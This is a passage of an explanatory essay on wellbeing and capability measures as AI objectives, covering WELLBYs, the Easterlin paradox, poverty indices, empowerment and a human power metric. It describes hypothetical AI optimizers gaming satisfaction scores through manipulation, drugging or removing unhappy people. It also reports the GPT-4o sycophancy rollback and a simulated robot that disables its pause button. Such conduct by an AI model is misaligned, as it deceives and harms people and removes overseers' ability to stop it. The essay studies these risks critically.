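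The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates. The first starts from the government's value of £70,158 for a year of life in good health. The Treasury assumes that a healthy person scores 8 and that a life no better than death scores 1, so a healthy year is worth seven WELLBYs, at about £10,000 each. The second uses a finding that 1 per cent more income raises life satisfaction by about 0.0196 points. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1 per cent is £307, which implies a value of roughly £16,000 a point.

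The value rises with prices and average incomes. A London School of Economics briefing on Parkes's work puts it at £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), Reeves referred to the 2021 version and did not announce a new one.

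Suppose that, in a trial, a befriending scheme raises lonely people's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. If 1,000 people take part, the scheme produces 1,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs. At the 2024 value, these are worth about £6.4 million, before a small discount for the second year. A council that could run the scheme for £3 million should do so, unless it has a better use for the money.

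The Treasury uses the same price for a point of life satisfaction for everyone, for fairness. The income method alone would value a point at only about £5,100 for someone earning £10,000, for the same reason that the Human Development Index puts such a low price on a year of life in South Sudan.

### Letting people set the weights

The main argument for life satisfaction is that people weigh up their own lives, so no committee has to decide how much friendship is worth relative to income. Analysts infer the weights by comparing the answers of people in different situations. In the UK, losing a job lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, on top of the effect of the lost income, and going from moderate to mild loneliness raises it by about 0.7. Easing two people's loneliness by that much for a year is therefore worth about as much as sparing three people a year of unemployment. Few experts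 would have chosen that ratio, and it may not be exactly right, because the Treasury is much more confident that unemployment causes the drop in satisfaction than that loneliness does.

The answers also come from people living with the conditions being assessed. Anglian Water, a water company, commissioned a study that matched life-satisfaction surveys with flood records. At the Treasury's value for a WELLBY, the estimated harm from sewage flooding inside a home was about £145,000 per property. Asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk of such a flood gave £101,500. One explanation is that people who have never experienced sewage flooding underestimate how bad it is.

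Fleurbaey adds that average life satisfaction is cheap to collect and easy to understand. Some campaigners want it to guide all of government. In its *UK Wellbeing Report 2026* (2026), the World Wellbeing Movement urges politicians to deliver "wellbeing growth", particularly for the people struggling most, and suggests an Annual Wellbeing Statement in Parliament to match the Budget.

Experts still make important choices, such as which of the four questions to use and how to convert the answers into money. People also care about things other than their own satisfaction. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, cite research by Benjamin and colleagues in which maximizing happiness explained only about 80 per cent of people's choices. Someone who moves home to look after a sick parent may expect to be less satisfied and do it anyway. A life-satisfaction score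 would record only the drop in satisfaction, whereas equivalent income, which uses people's preferences, could count the move as the right choice for them.

Surveys also can't detect a danger that nobody has noticed. The Treasury warns that small improvements in road safety are unlikely to show up in life satisfaction, because people don't feel a slightly lower risk of a crash. If an AI system stopped maintaining a dam without anyone noticing, life satisfaction downstream would be unaffected until the dam burst, and later surveys would leave out the people who died in the flood.

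### Why the score stays flat

At any given time, richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people, and average satisfaction is higher in richer countries than in poorer ones. But over decades of economic growth, average life satisfaction in many countries has hardly changed. This is called the Easterlin paradox, after the economist Richard Easterlin. Some economists dispute it, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Satisfaction has risen in China and in Central and Eastern Europe, for example, but not in most rich countries or in India. The puzzle isn't limited to income, since the Human Development Index has also risen in many countries whose people report being no happier.

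Easterlin's explanation is that people get used to what they have, so a richer life soon feels no better than the old one. Economists call this the hedonic treadmill. The other main explanation, called rescaling, is that people do feel better but grade their lives more strictly, because they can imagine a better life than their grandparents could.

A simple formula shows how rescaling works. Suppose people treat 0 as the worst life they think possible and 10 as the best, and space the other numbers evenly between them. Their answer is then

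10 × (*S* − *S*worst) / (*S*best − *S*worst),

where *S* is how satisfied they really are. In 1960 a woman has a true satisfaction of 60 and thinks lives range from 0 to 100, so she answers 6. By 2000 her satisfaction has risen to 72, but she now thinks that the best possible life would be 120, so she answers 6 again. Anyone reading the two surveys would conclude that nothing had changed.

Prati and Senik look for rescaling by asking people about the past. If someone asked this woman in 2000 how satisfied she had been in 1960, she would use her new scale and answer 60/120, or 5. In 1960 she had answered 6. If she remembers correctly, the gap between the two answers shows how far her scale has stretched. Prati and Senik adjust for errors of memory. They applied the method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008. The corrected series rises substantially, and how closely it follows GDP per person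 and the Human Development Index depends on the kind of rescaling they assume.

This doesn't prove that Americans became happier. Easterlin had already noticed that people rate their past lower than they did at the time, and thought they were judging their old circumstances instead of recalling their old feelings. Someone who remembers a cold house with an outside toilet may assume that they were miserable there. If so, the corrected series would rise with GDP because it reflected people's beliefs about material progress. Prati and Senik accept that the treadmill and rescaling fit the same data, that nobody has separated them, and that both may be occurring.

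Rescaling is a more convincing explanation in a crisis. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between. The global average also hardly changed in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown. With Prati and Senik's correction, both averages fall. Ukrainians may have partly adapted to the war, but it is much easier to believe that their idea of a tolerable life had changed. This is alarming for an auditor, because the average can stay steady through a national catastrophe.

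### Relabelling the scale

Comparing two groups at the same moment raises another problem, because the numbers on a satisfaction scale show the order of the answers but not how far apart they are. Suppose half the people in one town answer 5 and half answer 9, while everyone in a second town answers 6. The first town has the higher average, 7 against 6. But perhaps the step from 5 to 6 is the difference between despair and getting by, and the higher steps are small. If we relabel 5 as 2 to reflect this, the answers stay in the same order, but the first town's average drops to 5.5 and the second town comes out ahead.

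This trick fails if one group is ahead at every level of happiness, because then no relabelling can reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, prove that surveys can almost never show that one group is ahead at every level. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so people who all say "very happy" may differ in how happy they are. When researchers estimate the distribution of happiness behind the answers, the distributions of two groups nearly always cross, so some relabelling reverses the ranking.

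In an example published by the World Economic Forum (2014), two groups have the same share of people who are "not too happy", but Group A has more people who are "very happy", so it looks happier. Yet if happiness follows a bell curve in each group, Group A's curve must be wider, and its unhappiest members worse off than Group B's. By the standard statistical method, Group B is happier on average.

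In a companion paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings about happiness, including the Easterlin paradox, comparisons between countries, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. None held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. For example, whether the Easterlin paradox exists depends on whether the distribution is a bell curve or has a long upper tail.

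The best reply is that some relabellings are much more plausible than others. In the example of the two towns, the step from 5 to 6 has to be four times as large as each of the next three steps. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines this question at length. According to Prati and Senik's summary, it concludes that people treat scales with more than three possible answers as roughly linear, so the step from 3 to 4 means about the same as the step from 7 to 8. In an older experiment, people who were asked to match ages to five labels running from "young" to "old" divided the human lifespan into five equal intervals of 15 years, without being told to do so.

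This is enough to justify many comparisons in which the groups are far apart and people can choose from eleven answers. It is less useful to an optimizer, or to anyone checking one, because "roughly linear" allows some steps to be smaller than others, and a system that maximized WELLBYs would look for the smallest ones. If it takes less real improvement to move people from 7 to 8 than from 2 to 3, the system would spend its budget on people who are already doing well. The Treasury's method doesn't guard against this, because it assumes that the steps are equal and mean the same to everybody.

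### Raising the score without improving lives

An AI system with average life satisfaction as its objective could improve people's health, jobs and friendships, and probably would at first. But it would also have easier ways to raise the average. Whether all of these count as cheating depends partly on what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, so they accept some gains that other people would consider worthless.

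The crudest way to raise the score is to change people's answers. The system could hold interviews on sunny weekends, begin them with questions about people's grandchildren, or let a rumour spread that the benefits office reads the replies. People would feel no better, except perhaps during the interview, so hedonists would reject these gains, as would everyone else.

More subtly, a system could raise scores by lowering people's expectations. In the formula for rescaling, someone whose true satisfaction is 60 on a range from 0 to 100 answers 6. If the system persuades them that the best possible life is only 80, they answer 7.5. It could do this by hiding how well people live in other countries, or by gradually teaching everyone to expect little. Whether a hedonist should welcome the result depends on which explanation of the Easterlin paradox is right. If the treadmill is real, people with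 lower expectations enjoy the same life more, so the gain is genuine. If rescaling is the whole explanation, they feel the same as before and only give higher scores. Nobody can yet distinguish the two, so even a hedonist couldn't tell from the scores whether the system had done any good.

The system could also act on people's moods or brains directly, with a drug in the water supply or an electrode in every head. A hedonist would count the pleasure as a real gain if it lasted and did not cause greater suffering later, but many other people would not. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case against hedonism in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Most readers feel that something would be missing from such a life. Hedonists also object to the life-satisfaction question, because satisfaction is a judgement and not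 a feeling. A drug that made people judge their lives perfect without enjoying them any more would raise their answers to 10 without adding anything a hedonist values. The question about yesterday's happiness comes closer to measuring what hedonists care about.

Finally, the system could change the population being surveyed, as it could with the Human Development Index. If the 5 per cent of British adults who score 4 or less have an average of 3, removing them would raise the national average from 7.5 to about 7.7, its level in early 2019. The system could also select embryos for cheerfulness. The Treasury cites evidence that between a third and a half of the variation in well-being is fixed, presumably by people's genes, so this might raise the average more reliably than any social policy.

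Maximizing the total number of WELLBYs, instead of the average, removes the incentive to get rid of people who are moderately satisfied, but it requires a threshold score above which a life is worth adding. Compare 10 million people who score 8 with 80 million who score 2. If a life no better than death scores 1, as the Treasury assumes, the smaller population has 70 million points above that level and the larger one has 80 million, so the system should prefer the larger, more miserable population. But one small survey of British people put the level at about 2. At 2, the smaller population has 60 million points and the larger one has none. The difference between 1 and 2 hardly matters for pricing a befriending scheme, but it might decide which population an optimizer aims for if it could affect how many people are born.

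Hedonism alone can't settle this question, because it is a theory of what is good for a person and doesn't specify how to compare populations of different sizes. A hedonist who wants to maximize total pleasure would welcome additional happy people and would not count the death of someone who scores 6 as an improvement, even though it would raise the average.

### Chatbots that people like too much

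Nobody has yet trained an AI system to maximize a country's life satisfaction. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots rewarded for pleasing users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, endorsed bad plans, and encouraged people in their anger and doubts. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

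OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. Because the model had been trained partly on what users liked, their approval was a poor check on it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. The three chatbots used the same model with different instructions. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly about unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

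People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the other two did. They also became less satisfied with their interactions with other people, which they rated 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points.

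In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent of them, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that kept the version most people preferred would therefore have kept the sycophantic one.

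The harm in the three-week trial was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction with other people as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. They found no difference between the chatbots' effects on people's general mood. They cite several other recent trials of similar length with similar results, including one by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that it does not improve their well-being. So far, the evidence suggests that people's approval of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it improves their lives. It doesn't show that flattery makes people miserable, though three weeks may be too short to tell.

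The trial may also be a case of changing expectations, but here expectations rose, whereas an optimizer of life satisfaction would lower them. People saw their friends as often as before, and nothing suggests that the friends behaved worse. The friends may have seemed less impressive next to a companion that always understood. An AI system rewarded for each conversation would have no incentive to address this. One rewarded for overall life satisfaction would, but it could either send people back to their friends or replace the friends altogether.

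### Asking without rewarding

Life satisfaction is a more useful measure when nobody is rewarded for raising it. The ONS reports that life satisfaction in the UK moved broadly in line with GDP per person before the pandemic, but that the two then diverged. By spring 2026, GDP per person was 2.2 per cent above its pre-pandemic level, while average life satisfaction was still 0.2 points below its early 2019 level. Someone who saw only the GDP figures would think the country had recovered. People can't tell from the survey what is wrong, but it gives them a reason to investigate.

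Because a steady score could hide a disaster like the one in Ukraine, auditors should also ask people how satisfied they were a few years ago, and compare the answers with facts that don't depend on how people rate their lives. Lang, quoted by Medical Xpress (2019), prefers such facts to self-reports and suggests suicide, life expectancy, illness and environmental damage. Broader surveys of flourishing can also help. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes them as a standard for judging AI systems, but not as a ready-made reward.

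An AI system may influence people's answers to a well-being survey even if the survey is not part of its reward. A chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people can change what they expect of their friends, work and government without anyone intending it, and their answers will change as a result. To detect this, auditors would need to compare its users with similar people who rarely talk to an AI, and such people are getting harder to find.

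## Capabilities and human power

Life satisfaction, like the Human Development Index, shows how people's lives have turned out. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that progress also depends on what people could have done instead. A man who fasts for religious reasons may eat as little as a man who has no food, but only the fasting man has the option to eat.

### What people do and what they could do

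Sen calls the things people do and are their functionings. Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* gives being literate and riding a bicycle as examples. A person's capability is the range of functionings open to them. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) summarizes Sen's definition of capability as people's real freedom to achieve the beings and doings they value and have reason to value.

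Foster illustrates this with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Jill may have chosen teaching from a wide range of professions, or she may have preferred civil engineering but lived in a society that considers most professions, including that one, unsuitable for women. Her salary and working hours are the same either way, so an economist who looks only at the outcome can't tell the two cases apart. Foster adds that options matter even when they don't change the choice. If engineering is Jill's favourite, she becomes an engineer whether it is her only option or one of twenty, but she has more freedom in the second case.

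Measuring capabilities avoids one weakness of measuring life satisfaction. An AI system could make people more satisfied by teaching them to expect little, but this would not give them more kinds of life to choose from. But somebody has to decide which capabilities count, because nobody could list everything a person is able to do or be.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of all ten, and that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another.

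Sen accepted lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, and contributed to the Human Development Index, which uses three. But he declined to fix one list for every society and purpose. A study of famine needs different capabilities from a study of discrimination at work, and what people need to take part in society changes over time. He also thought a society should settle such a list by public discussion, rather than have theorists settle it in advance. This is a good principle for a democracy, but it is hard to apply to an AI system's objective, which its developers have to write down. If the list followed public opinion, the system would have an incentive to steer the discussion towards capabilities that are easy to provide.

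### Counting deprivations

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the most widely used practical method, which measures what poor people lack. UNDP and a research centre at Oxford have used it since 2010 for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index. Of the index's ten indicators, two for health and two for education have a weight of 1/6 each. The other six, which include clean water, sanitation, electricity and cooking fuel, have a weight of 1/18 each. A person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of everything they lack, and they count as poor if it is at least 1/3.

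Suppose the four people in a hamlet have scores of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The two with the highest scores are poor, so the share of poor people is 1/2, and their average score is 5/12. The index multiplies these two numbers, which gives about 0.21. Because the index includes the average score, it falls when a very poor person gains one thing they lacked, even if they are still poor.

Alkire and Foster's method shows whether the same people are poor, sick and uneducated, which the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index doesn't show. It takes all ten indicators from a single survey, so it can add up each person's deprivations before combining results across people.

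As an objective, the count has the same weakness as an income poverty line, because it gives more credit for helping people close to the cutoff. Suppose the person who scores exactly 1/3 is malnourished and lacks sanitation, clean cooking fuel and electricity. If an AI system connects this person to the grid, their score drops to 5/18 and they stop counting as poor. The index then excludes their remaining deprivations, including malnutrition, so it falls by 1/3 divided by the number of people. Connecting the poorest person in the hamlet would lower the index by only a sixth as much.

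The index measures functionings, so it can't distinguish someone who is fasting from someone who has no food. But very few people choose to live without a toilet or clean water, so at this level of poverty what people lack is good evidence of what they can't have. This makes the count a useful audit criterion in poor countries, but much less useful in rich ones, where most people are well above every cutoff and differ mainly in what they choose.

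### Three axioms that turn freedom into a count

Measuring the whole range of a person's options is harder. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a rule that ranks menus of options by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms, each of which sounds reasonable:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
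2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. If the same new option joins two menus, their ranking stays the same, and it also stays the same if that option is removed from both.

They proved that the only rule satisfying all three is to count the options. Under this rule, a menu of five options always offers more freedom than a menu of four, whatever the options are.

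The proof starts with menus of one option. By the first axiom, a menu with only the train and a menu with only the car offer equal freedom. By the third axiom, adding the bus to both keeps them equal, so "train or bus" equals "car or bus". The same reasoning shows that "car or bus" equals "car or bicycle", so all menus of two options are equal. Adding more options in this way shows that all menus of the same size are equal. Together, the second and third axioms rank every larger menu above every smaller one.

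Counting options gives absurd results when the options are trivial or nearly identical. Suppose Jill can become an engineer or a teacher, while her sister can only become a teacher but can choose among three village schools. Jill has two options and her sister has three, so her sister counts as freer. A government could also greatly increase everyone's measured freedom by offering each pension form in 500 slightly different colours.

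Foster traces the problem to the first axiom, which requires that having a job one loves as the only option is no better than having a job one hates as the only option. Even if we weaken the other two axioms to versions that almost nobody would dispute, the only rules left are to count options up to some limit or to treat all menus as equal. Foster thinks counting makes sense if we know nothing about the options except how many there are, but we usually know what people prefer.

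Using preferences creates other difficulties. If we rank menus by their best option, the other options have no value, and if engineering is Jill's favorite profession, she is no freer with twenty professions than with engineering alone. Foster also describes a rule that considers every preference Jill might turn out to have. Under this rule, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good by all of these preferences. Adding shades of grey that nobody would care about then doesn't increase freedom, but the rule can't rank two menus when the preferences disagree about which has the better best option.

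*Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, studies ways to rank menus by their essential options. On one interpretation, an option is essential if at least one reasonable preference would rank it first. To compare two menus, we combine them and find the essential options in the combination. The menu that contributed more of them ranks higher. The resulting rankings can form a cycle. Suppose three badly paid teaching jobs differ only in location, and a well-paid one is better than all three by any reasonable preference. The three bad jobs beat a menu of engineering and nursing by 3 to 2. Engineering and nursing beat the good teaching job by 2 to 1. The good teaching job beats the three bad ones by 1 to 0, because no reasonable preference would rank a bad job first when the good one is available. An AI system with this rule as its objective could move people from one menu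 to the next forever and count each move as an improvement.

### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at a similar measure from a different direction. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the future states of its surroundings. Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the sender is a person who acts, and the message is whatever happens as a result:

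empowerment = max [ *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*) ].

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the future state *S*, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's actions *A*. The difference measures how much the actions determine what happens. The maximum is over all the ways the person could behave, so empowerment measures the influence they could have, whether or not they use it. Someone with a reliable light switch has one bit of empowerment over the light. If one press in ten does the opposite of what it should, they have about 0.53 bits, and if the switch is disconnected they have none.

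A developer can calculate empowerment without knowing what anyone wants, which makes it attractive as an objective for an AI assistant. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that agents who seek power for themselves pursue things like knowledge, wealth and health. An AI system that sought only to empower others would then pursue these things for them.

When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that a person can bring about and tell apart. It ranks situations exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, so it also gives trivial options as much weight as important ones. For example, a bedside panel with four buttons might let a hospital patient call a nurse, open the door, raise the bed or order a meal. One press gives the patient two bits of empowerment. A screen with 100 dots that the patient can each turn on or off gives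 100 bits, so an assistant that maximized empowerment and could install only one of them would install the screen.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer a device with wide influence over things nobody cares about to one that lets a person achieve every goal they might have. The paper also examines how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This is no better as an objective, because a control panel on which every button does the wrong thing reveals its user's wishes as clearly as one that works. The paper concludes that only measures of whether people attain their goals can provide a guarantee.

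### Heitzig and Potham's human power metric

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure of human power. They want an AI system to increase people's power to attain a wide range of possible goals without guessing which goals people actually have. They state axioms for each stage of the calculation and prove which formulas satisfy them.

A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Jill is an engineer. The robot has a model of how Jill would behave if she pursued that goal. Her capability to attain goal *g* is 1 if the goal already holds. If it doesn't, and events haven't come to an end, her capability is

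*C*(*g*) = *γ* × (the expected value of *C*(*g*) one step later),

where *γ* is slightly less than 1. *C*(*g*) is therefore the probability that Jill would reach the goal if she tried, with a small reduction for every step of delay.

Her individual power combines her capabilities for all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*.

If Jill can choose with certainty among *k* mutually exclusive goals, *I* is log₂ *k*, so four such goals give her two bits. The exponent *ζ* must be greater than 1 so that the robot doesn't count luck as power, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With *ζ* at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, so *I* is log₂ 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so *I* is log₂ 1, or zero bits.

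The power of everyone together at one moment is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum is over people and *ξ* measures aversion to inequality. Take *ξ* = 1. If two people have four sure goals each, *P* is −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 16 sure goals and the other has one, *P* is −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The two people have four bits between them in both cases, but the robot would strongly prefer the equal split. However many goals the first person gains, *P* can't rise above 0 while the second has only one.

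Long-term power, which the robot tries to increase, combines *P* at all future times:

*L* = −log₂ E[ ( Σ *γ*ᵣ^*t* × 2^(−*ηP*ₜ) )^*ρ* ].

Here *P*ₜ is the aggregate power *t* steps from now, *γ*ᵣ is the robot's own discount for the future, and E is the average over possible futures. The term 2^(−*ηP*ₜ) is large when people have little power, so a fall in power in one period lowers *L* more than an equal rise in another period increases it. With *η* and *ρ* both 1 and no discounting, two periods with *P* at 1 give *L* = 0, while a period at 2 followed by one at 0 gives −0.32. A higher *ρ* makes the robot more averse to uncertain futures. The robot favors actions that raise *L* but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, partly because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

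The axioms behind *P* give people with little power more protection than most theories of welfare do. With *ξ* at 1, reducing someone from two options to one can't be justified by any gain to one other person who also has two. But the protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. Taking away one person's last choice adds 1/2 to the sum inside the logarithm, while doubling another person's options from 1,000 to 2,000 subtracts 1/2,000. The robot would therefore take away the last choice if that doubled the options of more than 1,000 such people. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, *ξ* would have to be about 33 to guarantee that no gain to eight billion others with two options each outweighs one person's last choice.

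### How the robot would behave

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the metric in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test included only one person, so it could not show how the robot would divide power among several.

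The 2026 paper also derives how many options its robot would offer people. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's robot allows for people's mistakes. In their model, a person facing *k* options picks the intended one with probability e^*β* / (e^*β* + *k* − 1), where *β* measures how reliably they choose. The robot's best menu has about (e^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1) options, or 19 when *β* is 3 and *ζ* is 2. That is better than thousands of options, but the person would still pick the wrong one 47 per cent of the time. With five options they would choose correctly 83 per cent of the time, and many people would prefer that menu.

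The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Obeying at once gives a capability of 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. The robot also makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

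The robot usually lets people pause it, but it disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove the power it gives them. If people pause it too often, it disables the pause button as well. In a simulated case where the robot raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it did so once the person's chance of pressing pause exceeded about one in eleven per step. The more helpful the robot is, the less often people can pause it before it disables the button. It would be most likely to disable the button by mistake when it was wrong about how much it was helping, which is also when people would most want to pause it.

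### Helping one person at another's expense

Most research on AI that empowers people has involved one assistant and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help. In five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

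They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

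The assistant harmed the bystander even though nobody had given it a reason to. In one layout, it pushed boxes it could not pull back towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box to release them because doing so didn't help the user.

More capable assistants were not always more harmful. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment did less damage when it could move any box than when it could reach only nearby ones, probably because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. Being able to freeze the bystander made the goal-inferring assistant far more harmful, but not the empowerment-maximizing one. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference to eliminate,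 while the other modeled the bystander as moving at random.

To reduce the harm, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 110 more layouts, including 106 where an assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders reached more of their goals, but users reached fewer. The equal weights were also arbitrary, and with many bystanders the assistant would need information about what each of them could do.

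The percentages show that empowering one person can easily disempower another, even when nobody intends it. They can't be used to estimate how often a real assistant would harm a bystander, because they come from small grids in which boxes hemmed in the user from the start. Maximizing a plain sum of both people's power wouldn't rule out such harm, since any loss to the bystander would be acceptable if it brought the user a slightly larger gain. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would give more weight to whichever person had less power, but it protects only the people in the robot's model.

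### Where the human power metric fails

Trivial options remain a problem even when the metric measures goals instead of outcomes. The axioms require the power from independent choices to add up, so four possible careers give two bits, 1,024 possible ringtones give ten, and both together give twelve. A robot that took away three of someone's four possible careers and supplied the ringtones would raise that person's power from two bits to ten. The formula for *P* limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss, but nothing similar limits how far a person's trivial goals can make up for the loss of their important ones.

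Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list of goals. They suggest instead treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. The result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world, so if the model distinguishes ringtones but not careers, only ringtones count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say a companion paper examines how an AI system with this kind of objective could manipulate its own list of goals.

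Treating every state as a goal also assigns power to people who have no choice. Suppose guards march a prisoner through 20 more rooms in a fixed order. The prisoner is certain to reach each state, so each one adds to the sum. With *γ* at 0.99 and *ζ* at 2, the prisoner has about four bits of power, as much as someone who can choose freely among 16 outcomes. The prisoner's empowerment would correctly be zero. Listing only final outcomes as goals would avoid this, but then somebody would have to choose the list again.

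People can also have a lot of power and still live badly. One axiom requires that power depend only on the pattern of a person's capabilities, not on which goals they are for. If Jill has a 90 per cent chance of staying free of pain and a 10 per cent chance of getting a purple front door, swapping the two chances leaves her power unchanged. The robot would have some reason to keep her healthy, because illness interferes with many goals, but little reason to treat pain that didn't stop her from doing anything.

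The preference for reliability can make this worse. Suppose a sick, unemployed man has a 50 per cent chance of recovering or a 50 per cent chance of finding work, depending on which he concentrates on. The metric squares these probabilities, so they add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum. If the robot could change the chances to 10 and 90 per cent, they would add 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. It would therefore give up most of his chance of recovery to make the job nearly certain, or the reverse, whichever was easier. Sen's phrase "have reason to value" was meant to exclude judgements like these, but the robot has no equivalent of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could gradually learn which goals people have and give those more weight. That would help, but the robot would then need to know what people want, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

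Every number in the calculation also depends on the robot's model of how people behave. Suppose the robot believes *β* is 5 when it is really 3. It offers 147 options instead of 19 and expects the person to choose correctly half the time, but the person does so only 12 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which they call "wishful thinking". A robot that overestimated people's abilities would record a large rise in human power without doing anything for them.

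### Who is on the list

Adding a person to the population lowers the aggregate unless that person has infinite power. When *N* people have *k* sure goals each and *ξ* is 1, *P* is log₂(*k*/*N*). Two people with four sure goals each therefore have a *P* of 1, and adding a third such person lowers it to 0.42, although the first two lose nothing. Halving the population raises *P* by as much as doubling the number of sure goals each person has.

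This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham chose deliberately. They wanted *P* to measure disempowerment, so they required that adding a person with unlimited power leave it unchanged. Adding anyone with less power increases the total disempowerment. This is harmless when the robot compares two ways of treating the same people, and the set of people in their model is fixed.

Whether the robot would gain from killing someone depends on whether the dead stay on the list. If one of the two people dies and is removed, *P* rises from 1 to 2. If the dead person stays on the list with zero power, *P* falls to −0.32, so the robot has a strong reason to keep both alive. The second rule is clearly better, but it doesn't settle how to treat people who are not yet born, which is a serious gap in an objective meant to guide an AI system across generations. The robot has a reason to discourage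 births if it adds people at birth, and no reason to protect them if it never adds them. Heitzig and Potham say only that problems of population ethics and of who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings, much as they do in theories of welfare.

### What Heitzig and Potham say in reply

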